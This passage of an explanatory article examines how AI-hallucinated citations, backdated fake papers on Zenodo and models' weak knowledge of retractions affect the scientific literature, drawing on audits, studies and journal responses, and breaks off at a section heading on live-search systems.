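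Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten commercial models for references in four fields and searched for them in three databases. The share of references without a confirmed match ran from 11.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. These shares are probably a little too high, since a web search on 75 of the supposed fakes turned up eight real works. All ten models did worse when asked for "recent" work than for "seminal" work. That fits the explanation above, because many documents cite a classic paper and few cite a new one. Naser also describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28 to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

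The models invented references only when asked for sources. When Naser put the same questions to them without asking for sources, none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, compared 36 documents by four AI systems and found more invalid references when prompts had stricter citation requirements. Looser prompts more often produced claims with no support. Insisting on sources may therefore just replace unsupported claims with invalid references.

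The newest models invent far fewer references than older ones. In 2023 two researchers found that 55% of the references GPT-3.5 gave them were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that these rarely invented a reference, though some other models still did. But progress has not been steady. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* tested eight generations of free ChatGPT models on the same legal drafting prompts. GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations, significantly more than earlier versions. Newer versions also cited more cases per document, so readers had more to check.

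### Estimating the total by subtraction

Experiments like these don't show how many fakes reach the literature, since authors may catch them first. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, extracted 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four collections. Three are preprint servers: arXiv (physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). The fourth is PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles.

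The team checked only whether each title existed and ignored errors in dates or page numbers. A program first searched for the title in an index built from two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found a match for 95.1% of references. Many of the rest were not academic works or had titles that the software had garbled. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, set aside entries that did not look academic, which left 2.33% unmatched. The model then cleaned up the remaining titles for a second search, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, the team looked up the rest in Google Scholar and accepted a title if the search returned a matching record or if several papers had cited a work of that name.

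Some real works were still among the unmatched titles, and the team did not try to sort them out one by one. Between 2020 and late 2022 the unmatched share had barely moved, so the team took that level as the rate of ordinary failures and counted only the rise above it:

hallucinated share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before ChatGPT

If 1.0% of references had no match in 2021 and 1.4% had none in 2025, the estimate would be 0.4%, even though nobody could say which references were fake. The table shows the actual results for August 2025, the last month of data.

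| Collection | References examined, 2020 to August 2025 | Hallucinated share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million (from a one-in-ten sample of papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The team's main estimate is 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025, which assumes that the trend up to August continued to December. In addition, almost two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the team examined only a tenth of the papers.

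The subtraction assumes that ordinary failures stayed at their old level. If researchers had started citing more obscure material after 2022, the method would count some of it as hallucination. But across arXiv's subfields, the share of hallucinated citations rises with the estimated use of AI in writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same pattern appears across individual papers. A change in citing habits would have to follow the spread of chatbots very closely to produce this pattern.

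The fake references are spread thinly across papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which at least half the references had no match rose by only 0.1 percentage points, while the share with a small proportion of unmatched references (up to a tenth) rose by 3.6 points. A typical affected paper looks normal and has one or two bad references. Its authors tend to be newcomers. On arXiv, last authors on affected papers had published 62.1% fewer earlier papers than those on comparable papers, but by 2025 the gap had largely closed because the output of last authors on affected papers had grown so fast.

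Hallucinated citations also distribute credit unevenly. Real scientists named in fake references had on average 68.8% more publications than the people named in comparable genuine references. The genuine references in the same papers also leaned towards prominent authors, which resembles the loss of variety that can happen even when every statement is true. Checking references can't correct this bias in the genuine ones, because the works exist and only the choice among them has narrowed.

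Zhao and colleagues then measured how many fake citations survived arXiv's moderation and journal review. They had access to 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. In August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were hallucinated, 4.5 times the share in accepted ones. The moderators don't audit reference lists, so they were probably reacting to other faults in the same papers. An estimated 78.8% of the fake citations still got through, because arXiv accepts far more manuscripts than it rejects. The team also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published journal versions and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated citations were still there.

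### Confirming fakes one at a time

Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, began a second audit after a fake reference nearly got into a commentary of his own. He told 林 (2026), in the Chinese newspaper interview *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he had used a chatbot to polish the text and had checked every citation because he knew that models invent them. The journal's editor still questioned one, which the chatbot had added and Topaz had missed.

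His team published *Fabricated citations: an audit across 2·5 million biomedical papers* in The Lancet on 7 May 2026. It covers papers from January 2023 to 18 February 2026 in the part of PubMed Central that anyone may reuse. The team began with each reference's PubMed identifier, the serial number PubMed gives each article. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, a program fetched that identifier's record and compared it with what the paper claimed to cite. References that didn't match went through several filters to remove false alarms, then through searches of PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team recorded a wrong identifier if the work turned up in any of these searches, and a fabrication if it didn't.

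The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that the rate rose from about 4 fake citations per 10,000 papers in 2023 to about 57 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The share of affected papers is lower because one paper can have several fake citations. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) puts that share at one in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers when the team checked.

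Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two fake references, which agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that fakes are spread thinly across papers. The worst, a urology paper, had 18 fakes among its 30 references. The rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, which is especially important because doctors who write clinical guidelines rely on reviews.

Both teams saw the steepest rise begin in mid-2024, about eighteen months after ChatGPT's release. Topaz's team suspects publication delays, since a paper takes 100 to 200 days to go from submission to print, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. That would explain only about half a year of the lag, and it can't explain why the rise came equally late on arXiv, where papers don't wait for a journal. Zhao and colleagues suggest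 the cause was the arrival of AI search and research assistants that assemble reference lists automatically. This explanation fits the dates better, but neither team tested it.

### Why the two counts are so far apart

The Lancet figure of 57 per 10,000 is a rate per paper, while Zhao and colleagues' 0.27% for PubMed Central is a rate per reference. Papers in the PubMed Central sample had about 51 references each, so 0.27% of references comes to roughly 1,400 fake references per 10,000 papers. That is about 27 times the Lancet team's rate for much the same literature, which was 51 per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025.

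Part of the remaining gap comes from different standards of proof. A population estimate includes every reference above the old baseline, whether or not anyone could show that it is fake. The Lancet team counted a reference only after it had failed every test, and designed the filters to discard doubtful cases, which means they also discard some fakes. Topaz told 林 that this caution is necessary when checking 97 million references, because even a tiny error rate would produce a great many false accusations. In a check of 500 records the team found a precision of 91%, so about one in eleven of the references it flagged was probably not a fabrication. As Practical Neurology notes, the check did not measure recall, the share of all fakes that the system catches.

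The larger part probably comes from the references that the Lancet team never examined. The papers contained 125.6 million references, and the team left out the 28.5 million that had no PubMed identifier. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so fakes are likely to be concentrated in that group. A commenter on the Retraction Watch report suggested that the fakes the team did find had identifiers because publishers' software had matched them to the nearest real article. The same commenter described a materials-science paper outside the team's scope with at least nine invented references, one credited to "J. Doe" and "J. Smith", and said that a search for that pair of names had turned up more than 300 other suspicious articles.

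The 4,046 are therefore best read as a minimum that someone could defend case by case, and the 146,932 as a rough estimate of scale. A third estimate is closer to the larger number. Nature (2026) and the company Grounded AI checked more than 4,000 2025 publications from five large publishers, and Nature concluded that tens of thousands of that year's publications might contain invalid references made by AI.

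### How a fake gets into the index

When a paper cites a work for which Google Scholar can find no page or file, Google Scholar may create an entry from the reference alone, marked "CITATION", with a title, authors and a link to the papers that cite it. This is useful for a book from 1930 that nobody has scanned, but it can also produce entries for invented papers.

Tay (2025), a librarian at Singapore Management University, traced one such reference in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*. It credited a nonexistent work to Williamson and Piattoeva, who had published on related topics in 2019 and 2020. Google Scholar had an entry for the work and listed papers that cited it. Some of those papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Few researchers used language models then, so if the dates are right, a person probably made the first mistake, perhaps by merging two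 real works.

Whoever made the error, it could then spread by copying alone. When one paper cites the work, Google Scholar creates an entry for it. A later author searching the topic sees a relevant title by known researchers, with citations from others, and copies the reference without checking that the paper exists. The citation count rises, which makes the entry look better established to the next person. A chatbot that searches the web can pick up the reference in the same way.

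Authors were already copying nonexistent references before chatbots were common, and models have added more of them. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries, which other papers cite but which lead to no real publication, have increased steeply since 2024 in all four collections. In their last matching step, they accepted a title if several papers had cited it, so a fake that enough authors had copied would have counted as real. This is another reason their estimate is low.

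They also warn that later models will learn today's fakes, because developers train on the same open papers, but they did not test this. A model could plausibly learn a fake reference that many authors have copied, since models learned "vegetative electron microscopy" from what seem to have been very few documents, but a fake that appears once is unlikely to have much effect. Newer models also do better on Queen and Zou's test, which suggests that any such effect has so far been weaker than the improvements in training and search.

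### What journals do about it

PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, retracted a commentary on immune tissue in the ageing brain on 6 July 2026, nine months after publishing it. The fullest account is in Chinese, by 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？* (roughly, "Who is to blame?"). The commentary's two authors, at Ariel University and Tel Aviv University, asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn a list of PubMed identifiers into formatted references and did not check the result. Most of the dozen or more references in the published commentary were to works that nobody could find in public databases. The authors had also used AI to make the first figure, which broke another of the journal's rules.

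The task they had asked for looks clerical, but a PubMed identifier contains no information about its article. A model that doesn't look the number up can only guess, and the surrounding text on brain immunology would steer it towards a plausible answer. An ordinary reference manager does the same job by fetching the record. Since the authors had started from real identifiers, they had presumably found real papers, which the conversion replaced with made-up ones.

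Other journals have responded unevenly. Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal's editors for fake references* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis retracted an opinion piece on academic freedom in the Journal of Further and Higher Education because of fake references. The journal's own editors wrote the piece and could not explain how the references had got there. A November 2025 paper in a Springer Nature pharmacy journal cites a nonexistent Nature article, supposedly by a cofounder of Retraction Watch. A year later the journal had not updated the paper, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn't updated article with fake reference* (2026).

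Editors disagree about the penalty. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argued in a commentary published with the Lancet audit that any paper with a hallucinated reference should be retracted, because its authors had taken responsibility for the whole text. Topaz and David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, would retract a paper only if the fake references support its conclusions, and would otherwise correct it. The second view seems fairer when a paper has a single fake reference in its introduction. But a fake reference shows that nobody read the cited work, and an editor cannot tell from the reference list which other works went unread.

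Current rules mostly make authors responsible for checking references. arXiv now threatens a one-year ban for submitting manuscripts with unchecked AI output, including invented references. PNAS holds authors responsible for anything a model generates. Taylor & Francis sends papers with doubtful references back to their authors and usually rejects those with more than a small proportion of them. In May 2026 a spokesperson for the Science family of journals said the journals already checked references automatically and had found no fakes in their published papers. The New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA said they also had tools for this, while the publisher PLOS was still looking for a suitable one.

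### The case for automatic checking

Topaz's team recommends that publishers run an automatic check on every reference list before peer review. The case for this is strong because the program only has to look up titles in existing indexes. The PNAS commentary would almost certainly have failed such a check at submission. Available tools include Grounded AI's Veracity and the free CiteAudit, which The Decoder describes in *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*. The check has to search for each reference, because the tests published with CiteAudit show that commercial language models are poor at spotting fake references by themselves.

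The usual objection to checking references automatically is that it raises false alarms. Before Zhao and colleagues turned to Google Scholar, 1.54% of references had no match, or about two alarms for every three papers, most of them false. That is unworkable for an auditor with millions of papers, but an editor with one submission can ask the author for a link or a copy, which an author who has read the work can supply in a minute. Requiring a DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers register for each article) would settle most cases without correspondence, provided that the program also compares the registered title with the cited one. The program should not accept a bare "CITATION" entry in Google Scholar as proof that a paper exists, because that would let through the fakes that authors have copied most often.

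Checking new submissions does not remove fake citations from papers already published. Someone has to screen those papers, and publishers have to issue corrections. Most publishers had not corrected even the cases that Topaz's team could prove.

Routine checks may also make careless work harder to spot. At present an invented reference is a fairly reliable sign of it, and the manuscripts that arXiv rejects are full of them. Authors who run the tool before submitting can delete the fakes and send in a paper that is no better researched. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, calls hallucinated references "low-hanging fruit" and worries more about real works that authors cite inaccurately or selectively on a chatbot's advice. An index can't show whether a source supports the sentence that cites it. The Cureus paper's reference to bixonimania would have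 passed every check described here, because the preprint existed and the reference gave its title correctly.

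## Backdated papers by invented authors on Zenodo

Checking that a cited paper exists does not help if the paper itself is fake. In spring 2026 an unknown person or group uploaded more than 1,600 papers by apparently fictional authors to Zenodo, a free research repository run by CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Each has a genuine DOI, so an automatic reference check would probably accept a citation to it. Each is also backdated to between 2020 and 2023, which makes many of them look older than ChatGPT.

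### The names models prefer

Brzozowski and Chung (2026, *The Ghost Couple*) found these papers because language models tend to reuse the same few names when they invent experts. Brzozowski had noticed this in an earlier project, while examining models trained on text written by Claude. A fictional Dr Elena Rodriguez kept appearing in five unrelated subject areas, because Claude had put her in all of them.

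To measure the habit, Brzozowski and Chung sent sets of 30 prompts to nine versions of Claude, one of Gemini and ten or eleven of OpenAI's GPT models (their description and their list differ by one). The first set asked for one fictional expert and the second for two people who work together. A third set, for Claude and Gemini only, asked for three. They then counted the answers in which each name appeared. These are the highest rates for each family:

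| Family | Favourite name | Share of single-expert answers | Usual partner | Share of pair answers with both names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Elena Vasquez | 67% | Marcus Chen | 23% |
| Gemini | Aris Thorne | 93% | Lena Petrova | 37% |
| GPT | Elara Voss | 23% | None | None |

The paper gives the peak for Elena Vasquez, in Claude Sonnet 4, as 66%, 67% and 73% in different passages. The first two both correspond to 20 answers out of 30, but 73% would be 22. The difference hardly matters with so few prompts, since the Claude pair's result of 7 answers out of 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 41%.

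Brzozowski and Chung write that the two names occur together far more often than chance would predict, but their data support a weaker claim. In Sonnet 4, Elena Vasquez was in 60% of the pair answers and Marcus Chen in 30%. If the names were chosen independently, they would appear together in 18% of answers, not far below the actual 23%. The link is clearer across all nine versions of Claude, where the names appeared together in 26 answers, compared with about 13 expected from independent choices.

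Newer versions of Claude use the name Elena Vasquez less often, and Sonnet 4.6 used it in only two of 30 answers. Brzozowski and Chung infer that Anthropic suppressed the name on purpose. That is possible, but they offer no evidence from Anthropic, and a change in training data could have had the same effect. The decline is also uneven, since Opus 4.5 used the name about twice as often as the older Opus 4.1.

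The habit is a small case of lost variety, since a few names replace the many that different people would have thought of.

### From the names to the papers

Because the favourite names differ between model families, Brzozowski and Chung could use them as search terms for AI-generated pages. Google returned hundreds, including an old Spanish-language site about volcanoes whose team page now lists Dr Elena Vasquez and Dr Marcus Chen as its experts. *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026) describes a company that sold supposedly human-written medical research and listed an Elena Vasquez as its founder. The company removed her after Maiberg reported that the research was AI-generated.

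On ResearchGate, a site where academics share papers, the searches found 436 publications. To see whether the names were spreading, Brzozowski and Chung counted the pages each month on which two of the favoured surnames appeared together, and did the same for ordinary surnames of similar origin, such as Ramirez in place of Vasquez. The ordinary surnames appeared together on 2 to 11 pages a month, while the count for the favoured ones rose sharply from December 2025 and reached 62 in April 2026. Brzozowski and Chung collected up to three pages of search results for each favoured name but only one page for each ordinary name, which could inflate the gap but doesn't easily explain the sudden rise.

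Some of the papers Brzozowski and Chung had collected named one of two journals, the *Journal of Functional Materials* and the *Journal of Computer Engineering*. They searched Zenodo for both titles and found 1,661 records. Six were genuine articles from a real journal with a similar name, which their authors had deposited under the publisher's DOI. The other 1,655 had DOIs issued by Zenodo.

Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, followed by a Liam Chen with 74. Brzozowski and Chung treat her ranking as confirmation because they had not searched for her. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because they had picked the journals after seeing them in papers by authors of this kind. She also accounts for fewer than one paper in twenty, and none of the other frequent authors' names is known to be especially common in the output of any model they tested. But eight Italian-sounding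 names appear on exactly 17 papers each, and real researchers do not publish such equal numbers of papers. A program that assigns names from a list would produce that pattern.

The upload dates also suggest that a program submitted the records. Zenodo received one or two of them a month through 2025, then 991 in March 2026 and 666 in April, or about 27 a day. Those two months add up to 1,657, two more than the whole collection, so at least one figure is slightly wrong. Brzozowski and Chung also report that 99% of the DOIs date from March and April, which would be about 1,638. The difference of around 20 records does not affect the argument.

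Their description of both journals as nonexistent needs correcting. They found neither title in Crossref, where most Western journals register their DOIs, but the Chinese journal *Gongneng Cailiao* uses the English name *Journal of Functional Materials*. Oriprobe's *Journal of Functional Materials* lists the contents of a 2016 issue, and Researcher.Life's *Check if your research matches the topics covered* gives the publisher as an institute in Chongqing. A website with the same English title copied the Chinese journal's ISSN, the serial number that identifies a periodical, so the first journal is better described as a counterfeit. The Zenodo papers are very unlikely to be from the real journal, whose 2016 authors nearly all worked at Chinese institutions.

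### Who sets the dates

A DOI links, through a central directory, to a document's current location. DataCite registers Zenodo's DOIs, which all begin with 10.5281/zenodo, and stores several dates for each. DataCite's *What is the difference between the "created", "registered" and "published" date* explains where these dates come from. "Created" is when the entry appeared in DataCite's system, and "registered" is when the DOI went live in the central directory. Both come from computers that the depositor does not control. "Published" comes from the description supplied with the document, so on Zenodo it is whatever date the depositor typed.

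The middle column below shows a hypothetical record with values typical of those Brzozowski and Chung report. For comparison, the last column shows a legitimate record of a real 2021 article whose author puts a copy on Zenodo in 2026.

| Field | Who sets it | Backdated paper | Genuine older article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Depositor | Elena Vasquez | The real author |
| Journal | Depositor | *Journal of Functional Materials* | A real journal |
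| Publication date | Depositor | 14 June 2021 | 14 June 2021 |
| DOI | Zenodo or the publisher | Zenodo's | The publisher's |
| DOI registered | Registration agency | 18 March 2026 | June 2021 |
| Zenodo page created | Zenodo | 18 March 2026 | 18 March 2026 |
| Link to the publisher's version | Depositor | Empty | Publisher's DOI |

A reader who opens the first paper sees a 2021 date and a journal title. Zenodo lists the page's creation date near the bottom, under "Technical metadata", as on an unrelated deposit by Leef (2026). To notice the backdating, the reader has to check that date or look up the DOI in DataCite's public database, where the published and registered dates are almost five years apart.

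The gap proves that the DOI did not exist in 2021, but the paper itself could be older, because researchers often deposit old work under its original date. Backdating is the best explanation only because there seems to be no earlier publication for the 2021 date to refer to. None of the 1,655 records has a publisher's DOI or a link to a published version. An honest author might leave the link out once, but hardly anyone would do so 1,655 times at a rate of 27 a day.

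Both journals have working websites that post PDFs under DOIs that lead nowhere. Brzozowski and Chung do not report whether any of the Zenodo papers appeared there before 2026. If some did, their dates might be accurate even though the journals are fake. Old captures of the sites in the Internet Archive could settle this.

### Which dates to trust

Someone collecting purely human writing might reasonably keep only papers published before 2022, but that filter would include every one of these records dated 2020 or 2021. Services that copy DataCite's data would repeat the false dates, and a program would have no basis for rejecting a complete record with a volume, an issue number and a working DOI.

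A safer rule uses a date recorded by somebody other than the depositor, such as DataCite's registration time or the date when Common Crawl or the Internet Archive first captured a page. Such a date shows that a document existed by then, so a page captured in 2021 cannot contain text from a 2025 model. But a document with a late timestamp may still be old, so a strict rule would throw out many genuine texts that reached the web recently, such as newly scanned books. It would also leave gaps, since the Internet Archive has no date for many addresses.

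Captures are stronger evidence of a paper's date than DOIs because they preserve the text. A DOI's registration time shows only when the identifier came into use, and the page it points to can be changed later. DataCite's *Best Practices for Tombstone Pages* tells repositories that remove an item to point its DOI at a notice. A dishonest publisher could use the same function to point a DOI from 2019 at a paper written last week. Nobody has reported this in the Zenodo case, where the DOIs are as new as the uploads.

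ResearchGate's dates are less certain. Brzozowski and Chung treat them as upload times that users cannot alter, and recommend them for dating fake papers. But one paper on their list, credited jointly to Aris Thorne and Elena Vasquez, is dated October 2024, about seven months before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4. Older models may already have favoured both names, as the tests included no Claude version from before May 2025. Or the date may not be the upload time. A few test uploads would show whether ResearchGate accepts false dates.

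### What the names cannot prove

Some real people are named Elena Vasquez or Marcus Chen, and some may well be scientists. Brzozowski and Chung accept that they may have misclassified a real researcher. For the cases they describe in detail, they looked for a person with the author's name in the stated field and at the stated institution and found nobody. An author's name is no reason to suspect a paper without such a check.

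A name does not even show that a model wrote the page it is on. A customer testimonial component that web designers can download includes Elena Vasquez as a placeholder reviewer, and anyone who forgets to replace the name publishes it without using a model. Brzozowski told Maiberg that text containing these names is feeding back into the training data of all models, so a name may also soon stop indicating which company's model wrote a text.

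Brzozowski and Chung also do not analyse the prose of the Zenodo papers. They infer from the invented authors, the fake journals and the pace of 27 papers a day that models wrote them. The inference is strong, because few people could write that fast, but a program that reworded existing articles could have kept the same pace.

Nobody knows who uploaded the papers or why. Brzozowski and Chung think somebody saw that the fake journal sites lacked working DOIs and used Zenodo to supply them. Whoever runs those sites is an obvious suspect, but anyone could have copied the titles. Invented authors gain nothing from publications, but the papers cite real work, so the uploader may have wanted to raise certain researchers' citation counts. Listing the works that the 1,655 papers cite most often would be a good test of this.

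If that was the aim, it had not succeeded by May 2026. None of the 1,655 records was in Semantic Scholar, and the citation lists of real papers did not include them. The paper warns that Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar index invented authors without verification, and Maiberg repeats the warning, but it concerns other papers, such as two attributed to an Elara Voss.

### Zenodo's rules and the problem of removal

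The uploads appear to break several of Zenodo's rules. *What content is not suitable for Zenodo?* excludes fake journals, AI-generated papers with no human research behind them, and bulk deposits by publishers trying to avoid DOI fees. *What is your usage policy for generative AI for depositors?* also rules out bulk submissions of AI-generated content, although failing to disclose AI use is not in itself grounds for removal.

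Enforcement is harder, because Zenodo lets anyone with a free account upload and does not judge scientific quality. *How does Zenodo deal with spam?* describes an automatic classifier and human moderators who are not experts in the subjects they review. Zenodo also makes new users' uploads less visible to search engines, which might be why the papers had not spread further. But the papers got DOIs anyway, and all 1,655 were still active in DataCite in May.

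Neither Brzozowski and Chung nor Maiberg reports a reply from Zenodo or DataCite, and it is unclear whether Zenodo has since removed the papers. Zenodo had already faced spam and AI-generated content, which a talk about running the repository covered at a CERN meeting that September (CERN, 2025).

Removing the papers would hide evidence of the backdating from the public. DataCite advises repositories to change the status of a removed item's DOI. According to DataCite's *DOI States*, the entry then disappears from the public database, though other DataCite members can still see it. The DOI keeps working and should lead to a notice of removal. Services that had already copied the record would still have the false 2021 date, but the public could no longer look up the registration time that shows it is false. Zenodo could avoid this by giving the DOI's registration time on each removal notice.

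## Retracted papers and what language models know about them

A repository that finds a bad paper can delete it or leave it up with a warning. Deleting Zenodo's backdated papers would also hide the evidence. Journals usually leave a bad paper up and attach a retraction notice.

*How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) distinguishes retraction from milder and harsher steps. An author can withdraw a manuscript before publication, and a journal can correct a minor error that leaves the findings intact. A retracted article normally stays on the publisher's website with a changed title, a watermark and an explanation. Removal, the harshest step, takes the article off the site. The Association for Computing Machinery keeps removed works in a private archive, so outsiders cannot check what it took down.

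Journals can also publish an "expression of concern" when they have doubts about a paper. The journal Science attached one to a well-known study in which talking to a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. The researchers had found inconsistencies in their data but say the results hold up on reanalysis, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*.

Retracted papers are a good test of whether corrections reach language models, because retraction is the most formal way to correct a published paper. Most are not AI contamination, because people wrote them.

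### Where to look up a retraction

A reader can check whether a paper has been retracted on the journal's own page, in Crossref, which links an article's DOI to its retraction notice, or in PubMed, which labels retracted biomedical articles. The most complete well-known list is the Retraction Watch Database, which Crossref acquired in 2023. It held more than 59,000 retractions in May 2025 (Retraction Watch, 2025) and more than 67,000 by late summer 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Researchers appeal misconduct finding over studies of trans youth*. The database is growing by six or seven thousand entries a year, though some of the additions may be older retractions. Journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, a record.

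Retractions come in batches. Two publishers, Hindawi and IEEE, account for nearly half of the 46,087 retractions that Oppenlaender analysed. Elsevier retracted about 4 of every 10,000 papers it published, while Hindawi retracted 320. The gap reflects both how many bad papers publishers accept and how willing they are to retract them. Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026) reports one journal's batch for October 2026. The journal's publisher, Taylor & Francis, suspects paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated manuscripts.

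Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, tallied the reasons for about 12,650 retractions made before December 2022. Notices often give several reasons. Errors or unreliable results were cited in 27%, paper mills or manipulated peer review in 22%, image problems in 17%, plagiarism in 11%, duplicate publication in 10% and fabricated or falsified data in 7%. A retracted finding is not always wrong, since a plagiarised or duplicated one may be true.

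AI may be contributing to some of the newer retractions. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) searched titles and abstracts for twelve terms that language models overuse. Among articles from 2024, 15.8% of the retracted ones contained at least one of these terms, compared with 8.1% of the others. The study treats AI's contribution only as a hypothesis to test, because retractions are uncommon and may reflect many quality problems unrelated to how a paper was written.

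None of the lists of retracted papers is complete. RetractBASE's *2025 Annual report* describes an open database with more than 130,000 records, about twice as many as Retraction Watch has. RetractBASE also counts withdrawn publications and draws on sources such as Google Scholar, so some of the difference is probably due to definitions. Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of Retraction Watch, avoids calling its database comprehensive because accurate entries have to be made by hand.

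The lists also include papers that nobody has retracted. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) combined Retraction Watch's data with that of Scopus, a large citation database, and looked up 219 of the most publicised articles. Only 144 had an ordinary retraction notice. Journals had retracted and replaced another 26, attached expressions of concern to 16 and taken no official action on 11.

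### Why the notice stays behind

A retraction watermark on a publisher's site does not appear on copies of the paper elsewhere. The retraction notice is often a separate article, so a web crawler collects the paper and the notice as unrelated documents. Filters that discard very short pages may drop the notice, which can be only a few sentences long.

Even a perfect label would come too late for a model trained before the retraction. In May 2025 a Springer Nature journal published a study claiming that ChatGPT greatly improves students' learning. Other work cited it hundreds of times before the publisher retracted it, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. A model whose training data ended between publication and retraction could have learned the claim and the praise for it, but not the retraction. Oppenlaender found that the median delay before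 retraction ranged from weeks at some publishers to years at others. The Cureus article that cited bixonimania was retracted after sixteen months, and the PNAS commentary with invented references after nine.

However, timing does not explain most of the failures researchers have found. Only eight of the 217 articles that Thelwall and colleagues tested first drew serious criticism after the model's training data ended.

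### Asking models about retracted papers

In September 2024 Thelwall and colleagues gave ChatGPT 4o-mini the titles and abstracts of those 217 articles and asked it 30 times to grade each article's quality on the scale used in British research assessments. They had picked heavily publicised articles because a model was most likely to have learned about those retractions. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or a relevant error, and 73% of the articles averaged between 3* ("internationally excellent") and 4* ("world leading").

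The team did not ask about retraction in the prompt, so the model might have had the information without using it. The team also mistakenly submitted two retraction notices in place of abstracts, and these scored 1.01 and 1.13. This suggests that a warning in the prompt lowers the score, although a notice would score badly anyway because it reports no research.

The team then took 61 claims from retracted articles and asked ChatGPT ten times whether each was true. Of the 610 answers, 404 (66%) wholly or partly endorsed the claim and seven called it false. One of the claims was that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah. The species is based on a single forged fossil, and the journal retracted the article in 2012. But most of the other claims could still be true, and the team did not test claims from sound papers for comparison. The answers were more cautious about health controversies.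 They consistently cast doubt on five claims, three of them about COVID-19.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent articles to three models that anyone can download and run offline. All the articles had been retracted before October 2023, and the models' training data ran to mid-2024 or later. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 29 as retracted (18%), Google's Gemma 3 27B identified 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B identified 19 (12%).

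The correct answers were not random guesses, since all three models identified the same 14 articles and independent guessing would have produced about one such match or none. The models had evidently learned about a few famous cases, but their explanations were mostly wrong about journal names, volume numbers and reasons. When they answered "no", they often explained that the title and abstract contained no sign of a retraction. Some of the misses may therefore reflect how the models interpreted the question rather than what they had learned.

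For comparison, Thelwall ran the same prompt on 34,070 sound articles from eight journals. The models falsely claimed 28 times that an article had been retracted. In a separate run on the full texts, some of the false claims included a complete, invented retraction notice.

### What a "retracted" verdict is worth

False alarms look negligible next to 34,070 articles, but retracted papers are rare too. The yearly retraction rate passed 0.2% in 2022, according to *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens* (2025). Suppose, then, that 2 in every 1,000 papers are retracted and someone asks a model about 100,000 papers:

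- Of the 200 retracted papers, the model catches 18%, or 36.
- Of the 99,800 sound papers, it wrongly flags 28 in 34,070 (0.082%), or about 82.

share of "retracted" verdicts that are right = 36 / (36 + 82) ≈ 31%

More than two thirds of the accusations would be false. The result depends heavily on the assumed retraction rate, as Oppenlaender's figures for two publishers show:

| Papers from | Retracted per 100,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Verdicts that are right |
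|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | 40 | 7 | 82 | 8% |
| Assumed average | 200 | 36 | 82 | 31% |
| Hindawi | 3,200 | 576 | 80 | 88% |

The false-alarm rate is also rough, because the 28 errors are the total for three models, which gave only 48,831 usable answers between them. Dividing by that number and using the models' average catch rate of 15% raises the middle row to about 35%. But the 18% catch rate is the best model's result on famous articles. If a model caught only 5% of ordinary retractions, about 11% of the papers it flagged would actually be retracted.

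A "not retracted" verdict is almost useless. In the middle row, the model would give that verdict to 99,882 papers, 164 of which were retracted, so a reader's risk of relying on a retracted paper would fall only from 0.20% to 0.16%.

### Systems with live search

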